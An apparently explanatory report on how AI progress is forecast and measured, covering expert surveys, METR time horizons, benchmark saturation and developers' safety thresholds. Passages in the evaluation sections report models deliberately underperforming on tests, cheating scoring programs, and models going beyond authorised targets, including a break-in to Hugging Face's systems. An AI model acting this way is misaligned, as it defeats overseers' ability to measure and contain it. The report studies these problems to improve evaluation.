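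Individual forecasters, expert or not, were no more accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, so the result does not show that a trend line is the best guide to AI in particular. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. Members of the educated public scored at only about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

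The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run danger deserved more trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. So the fact that some people underestimated AI benchmarks and others came closer does not settle who is right about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030 and may help. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

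### A biological capability that had already arrived

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the institute asked experts when AI would match a team of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but models could already do it.

Unlike the 2022 forecasts about the 2025 Olympiad, these experts' mistake was about what AI could already do, so up-to-date test results would have corrected it. This kind of mistake also matters more for policy. An expert who thinks a dangerous ability is at least five years away will assume that any estimate of the harm it could do is about future models, when it describes models that people are already using.

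### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask mainly about events that respondents place decades away. Katja Grace and colleagues asked in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 13 years earlier in the second survey, 2047 instead of 2060. The median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier, 2116 instead of 2164.

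The 2023 median dates were 2047 for machines doing every task better than people and 2116 for machines doing every occupation better. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Grace and her colleagues were surprised at how much the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" mattered. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole shift from 2022 to 2023. That shift is still informative, since the same questions produced earlier dates the second time, but a planner who wants a specific year could take either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey.

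Wording matters even more for tiny probabilities. In an experiment published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. A researcher at the institute has argued that this problem is specific to eliciting very low probabilities and has little bearing on ordinary survey questions. That seems right, but governments ask AI experts to estimate very low probabilities of very large harms.

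*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of seven, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The median means only that respondents thought a solution as likely to come before 2054 as after it, so it did not rule out 2026, but being 28 years out on a 30-year forecast is still a poor result. Todd did little better, having given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

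### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since mid-2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, usually every month. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their minds, which is hard to tell from surveys that draw new respondents each time. The panel answers questions about 2040 as well as questions whose outcomes will be known within a year or so.

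The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round of the institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

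People tend to quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which is that such an agreement comes this century. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening must be later than 2050. That date falls where the conditional probability reaches 50 ÷ 80, or about 63%. Experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date is probably in the second half of the 2050s.

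The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that the best model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced before the survey opened. So a model with nearly the ability that the panellists forecast for December already existed when they were first asked.

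The public's median fell immediately. The experts' and superforecasters' medians have almost certainly fallen since, because Todd judged in October that his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

The panel seems to have chosen the wrong trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is close to the long-run rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, for tasks that models complete half the time. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast. The median expert's date of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon also looks doubtful. Starting from the May figure, the horizon would reach eight hours in late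 October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every seven.

Forecasters who knew the data well were unsure which trend to trust. Todd writes that he often placed his early forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, did much the same in January 2026. The older trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. Weeks later METR measured about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for its predecessor. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She may have judged it too harshly, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

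An earlier round had missed more dramatically. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast five years early. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three. The experts were too cautious, but their forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differed by about three problems.

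Panellists also underestimated what AI companies would earn. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Forecasters who did badly at predicting AI's capabilities may therefore have been better at predicting how slowly it would change the rest of the economy.

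One of the panel's first questions drew justified criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although an expected share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" will answer 30% whether they are barely confident or nearly certain of that figure. Someone who sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress might reasonably answer 51%, or might answer 100% because everybody would choose "rapid" if that happened. After critics raised the problem in November 2025, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

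Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose, and may have come to see the slow scenario as the minimum. One of the researchers replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, people read the same description very differently, and could give identical answers while expecting quite different things.

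### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its forecast dates, its reasons and its revisions. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its members' median estimates were later. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario as a prediction for 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while he and his colleagues were writing it, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

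| Revision | Milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding (the group's model) | 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding (Eli Lifland) | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% before 2029 to likely in 2027 |

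When the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in late 2025, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the researchers as "backpedaling". The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the change to a new assumption, kept for less than a year, that AI would speed up AI research less than previously assumed before it could fully automate coding.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 12 months later, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% to 75%,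 and Todd cites a newer estimate from their group of 70 to 90%.

The group then shortened its timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says one reason was that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought was needed to fully automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group had concluded by August that nobody knew what time horizon full automation would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue, and its dates moved only slightly.

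The largest jump came on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model. The forecasters now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

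The group revised its forecasts in both directions, which is to its credit. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 40% may think next month's news is equally likely to move them to 60% or to 20%, but if they expect to go up whatever the news, they should go up now. The surveys of AI researchers and the panel's ratings of AI's impact have both moved towards faster change, which suggests that respondents have been slow to learn from earlier surprises. This is weak evidence, since a few unexpected breakthroughs would push every forecaster the same way. Frequent revision also disrupts planning, since anyone who planned around the group's December dates would have had to start again by November.

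### The case against short timelines

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI, but in earlier decades experts badly overestimated it. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) records that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These examples show that leading researchers can be decades too early, but not how common such failures were, because the archive lists only failed and still-open predictions.

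People who expect very fast progress have also been wrong recently. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that AI had not reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours, although there had been reasonably compelling arguments that it would by then. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. He estimated that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

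Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued against a prediction of AGI by 2027 on the grounds that language models could not reason, that good training data might run out and that nobody knew how to stop models inventing facts. His evidence on reasoning included a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people 84%. Models have since solved open mathematical problems, so his argument about reasoning no longer holds. He also pointed out that much of what experts know is never written down, which leaves models with little to learn it from. That concern remains, because the clearest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

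METR found some support for it in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR also gave models work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its overall index of capabilities.

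The most detailed reply to the November forecasts came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence only that AI can help automate AI research. METR's estimate does not show whether this automation would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. Many people with long timelines accept that the automation may happen soon but doubt that it would have this result, because other fields may need data that researchers can only collect slowly.

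He also questions how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling the trend in experimental computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. It is hard to settle how much AI contributed while Anthropic keeps the figures private.

Third, Tadepalli questions what staff say about their own work. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's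 question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so 1.3 underestimates the total effect. The true speed-up is probably between 1.3 and 12 times, a range too wide to settle the disagreement.

Tadepalli also suspects that people changed their minds too readily in one direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many commentators rethinking their timelines after METR's report, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Because they were all responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

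### Who answers, and how forecasts change events

People who respond to a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect AGI soon and half do not, but 20% of the first group reply and only 10% of the second. Two-thirds of respondents will then expect AGI soon. Kannegieter mentions the concern that non-response could have skewed the big researcher surveys towards early dates. If it did, the median forecast among everyone invited was later than the published one, and even further from what has happened in mathematics.

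The Forecasting Research Institute chose its panel partly by profession. In the first three rounds, it made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 20. A different mix of professions would therefore probably not have changed the medians much. However, people who agree to answer questions about AI every month may still be unusual in some other way.

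Tournaments are less open to selection bias than Todd's review, because their organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit after seeing the results, though he included his own failures. But questions that resolve quickly are mostly about test scores, and a forecaster can predict those well without knowing when AI will transform the economy. The surveys of researchers cover the larger changes directly, though most of the answers won't be known for decades. With a model like the AI Futures Project's, critics can see which assumption most affects the predicted date and test it early. The assumption about research speed-up failed in November, long before any of the group's predicted dates.

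Forecasts can also change what they predict, a problem Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A prediction that AGI is close may attract investment that brings it closer. Kannegieter noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who forecast AGI by 2027, was raising money for an investment fund based on that view. Kannegieter also worried that leaders who believed in a decisive race would feel justified in doing almost anything to win it.

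Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down because of what they expect in 2027, but they assume in their forecasts that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption is sensible, but it means nobody will be able to score the forecasts if companies do slow down.

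## What capability tests measure and where they mislead

Most of the AI forecasts that could be checked so far predicted test scores. These tests, called capability evaluations, are usually sets of tasks with scored answers. A score shows how one model did on particular tasks in a particular set-up. Governments and developers want to know something broader, such as whether a model could do a programmer's job or break into a power company's computer systems, and they have to infer that from the score.

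### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 programming tasks. If those tasks are typical, it should pass about 80% of similar tasks. Concluding that a company could replace its programmers with the model also requires assuming that programmers spend their time on such tasks and that a passing answer is good enough to use.

Answers that pass a capability test are often not good enough to use. In March 2026 METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which AI agents (models with tools for acting on a computer) try to fix problems in real software and a program checks the result. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would produce acceptable work on about 40% of the tasks, although METR notes that agents might do better with human feedback or more effort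 to draw out their abilities.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They try a new model on a small practice set, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, check whether it had enough room to work, and review any runs that look like cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks.

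Because elicitation is never perfect, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a task without cheating or having seen the answer can do the task, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better set-up.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure expresses AI ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files contains commands, took people a few seconds. One task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

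The researchers hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. More than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

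chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

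For example, take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of a fifth of that. The formula gives these chances:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 20% |

Someone who needs 99% reliability could therefore trust this "16-hour" model only with five-minute tasks. The five-minute figure is calculated from the formula, not measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

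The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to be how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

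The measure also depends on which people METR times. Its professionals start each task without background knowledge, as new employees would. When Kwa and colleagues tried problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If those ratios held more widely, work that takes a contractor 16 hours would take someone who knew the project about one to three hours.

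### Claude Mythos Preview and the limit of the task set

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, the longest of which takes about 30 hours. Thirty-one were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of those.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and wide uncertainty, and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, whose lengths, as Cotra points out, are more often guesses. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was already so wide for the same reason.

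"At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and recording it as "16 hours" mistakes a limit of the test for a limit of the model. The 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes is more dependable because the test set has many more tasks of about that length. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had used Mythos Preview's score on a combined index of tests to predict horizons of about 6 hours at 80% and 40 hours at 50%. The 80% prediction was about twice the measured figure, and METR's tasks were too short to test the 50% prediction.

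Other evidence suggested that models could sometimes do much longer tasks. In April, METR reported early results from a test called MirrorCode, in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. But an agent rebuilding an existing program has an unusually clear target, so these results do not show that agents could do weeks of ordinary work.

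Longer tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks. By the time the timing was finished, models might be too capable for the tasks to measure their limits.

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Both additions make the results less certain, because the lengths of very long tasks tend to be estimates and people must judge the answers to open-ended ones. Yet METR needs such tasks to learn whether AI can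 take over research. That question is more urgent because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### What a doubling time does to a plan

The 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Kwa and colleagues calculated that it had doubled every 207 days. Using its enlarged task set, METR found doubling times of 196 days for trends starting in 2019, 131 days for 2023 and 89 days for 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a change from about threefold to about tenfold growth a year.

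The choice between these rates matters a great deal for planning. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *m* months is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, and a three-and-a-half-month one by about 10.8. The table starts from 16 hours, the lower bound for Mythos Preview.

| Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
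|---|---|---|
| 6 | × 1.8 = 29 hours | × 3.3 = 52 hours |
| 12 | × 3.3 = 52 hours | × 10.8 = 172 hours |
| 24 | × 10.8 = 172 hours | × 116 = 1,856 hours |

Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours). Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government has until about April 2028 at the slower rate and April 2027 at the faster one. A legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law would finish in time only at the slower rate.

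In early 2025, it was reasonable to assume that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every seven months. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of 166 to 240 days, and their central estimate for when AI could complete one-month tasks was mid-2029. A planner who copied only the seven-month figure would have missed their warning that o3 was above the trend and that progress might have sped up since 2024.

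It is hard to tell from one new model which rate is right, because after six months the two rates' predictions differ by a factor of only 1.8, while the interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human timings and found that a systematic error in them could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

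The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because much of the error is common to all models. If METR has overestimated how long its tasks take, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth from one model to the next is about right. ErnestScribbler's changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time.

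Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's enlarged set, an early GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and o3 had one of about 2 hours. Models passed through the easier range below 30 minutes in the same years that growth seemed to speed up, so the scale may explain some of the speed-up. It would not explain continued fast growth beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian found a steadier relationship between human time and difficulty.

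### Why a model can look weaker than it is

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, took 14 months. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 (Latent.Space, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The later score is on a revised version of the test, so the two are not exactly comparable, but no plausible revision would account for a gain of more than 90 points.

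The speed is a problem for any institution that reviews its assumptions once a year. An official who learned in July 2025 that models failed 95% of these problems had good evidence of a weakness. Fourteen months later, the weakness was gone and the test could no longer measure progress.

Saturation matters more when a test measures a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, as 100%. A later model could be far better at attacking computers and still get the same score, so anyone who compared only the scores would see no change. A saturated test in one field is also no reason to think that a model has mastered others. The model that scored 100% on ExploitBench scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use.

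Weak elicitation can also hide ability, though its effect varies. When METR moved its tests to different software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old system to 6.0 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences were well within the margins of error, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old system when METR compared the results task by task. METR knew both systems well, but an evaluator with a few days and unfamiliar software could miss much more.

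Finally, a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, or behave better than it otherwise would. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how staff checked GPT-5 for deliberate underperformance. They used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be holding back. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave them more confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviewing written reasoning works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour and the developer lets evaluators see it.

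Models' ability to recognise that they are being tested is a particular problem for tests of conduct. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been able to tell that it was being tested, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

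### Why a model can look stronger than it is

Contamination happens when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented it across widely used tests. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It gets that fifth right and solves 40% of the remainder, so its score is 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 52%. The extra 12 points would disappear on new questions. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping questions secret or replacing them often, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good.

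Cheating also inflates scores. A model that finds a flaw in the scoring program can pass without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them. They found many cases of cheating when they evaluated GPT-5.

A larger problem is that test tasks are tidier than real work. They come with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and nobody changes the requirements halfway through. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both.

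That finding dates from early 2025 and covers only tasks that a computer could score, which leaves out much of the work people care about. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models intensively in these fields because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks harder to check.

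In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and at work is enormous. He used a combined index of test scores to estimate models' 80% time horizons and compared these with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where staff give AI real tasks. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

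Part of this gap may come from the method. Naam's larger figures are extrapolations from an index rather than METR measurements, and Todd's similar extrapolation for Mythos Preview was too high by a factor of two. If the companies count the time their own staff would need, their tasks will also look shorter than METR's, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. A twofold error and an 18-fold error would together produce a 36-fold gap. There is no evidence that both errors were that large here, so real work is probably harder for the models, but by much less than 33 times.

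A high average can also hide unreliable performance. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get five answers in a row right 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time, and 100 in a row only about 5% of the time. A test that gives the model one try at each question would show only the 97%. An agent working through a long task can do better if it notices and corrects its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that an early GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failed attempts, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know both how often the model makes errors and how well it recovers from them.

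### Combining many tests into one index

Because individual tests saturate, Epoch AI combines many of them into the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which places models on one scale so that people can compare them over time. According to Todd, the index draws on 37 tests.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that simultaneously estimates how difficult tests are and how able the test-takers are. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a test is σ(*s* × (*c* − *d*)), where *c* is the model's capability, *d* is the test's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The same *c* has to fit all the tests the model has taken.

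This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 50% on a hard test and 90% on an easy one, while model B takes only the same easy test and scores 50%. If *s* is 1, A's results put the hard test 2.2 units above the easy one. A's capability equals the difficulty of the hard test and B's equals that of the easy test, so A is 2.2 units ahead. When one test saturates, harder ones can be used to measure the most capable models.

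Because the index combines all results into one number, a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at judgement can have the same score as one with the opposite strengths, although the two pose different risks. The index also reflects only the abilities that its tests measure. The two highest-scoring models still fell short on the real work that Hong gave them.

The choice of scale can even affect whether progress seems to have sped up. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes some internal tests, Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months' progress in two months. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

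When outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos Preview looked about on trend. Todd treated this as a conflict between two indices and guessed that Anthropic's index gave more weight to programming. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data, and one of Todd's footnotes supports this. The two results may also be compatible. The converted figures compare Mythos Preview with models from across the industry, and Anthropic had been behind on this index, so it could have jumped ahead of its own trend by catching up with the industry.

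Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, so test scores can show which model is better but not by how much. Time horizons have the same problem even though they are measured in hours, as Fithian's finding about 3-minute and 30-minute tasks shows.

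If Lewis is right, a statement such as "progress has doubled in speed" is always relative to a particular scale, and a government that relies on it should check whether another reasonable scale gives the same answer. Testing a specific task doesn't require a general scale. For example, the AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could take over its simulated network, though the result applied only to that network and to the version of the model it tested.

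## How AI developers decide whether a model has become dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets capability thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one. The companies apply these frameworks to their own models and have revised them several times, often because a threshold that had seemed clear became hard to apply as models approached it.

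### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The last covers models that automate research, especially AI research, because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

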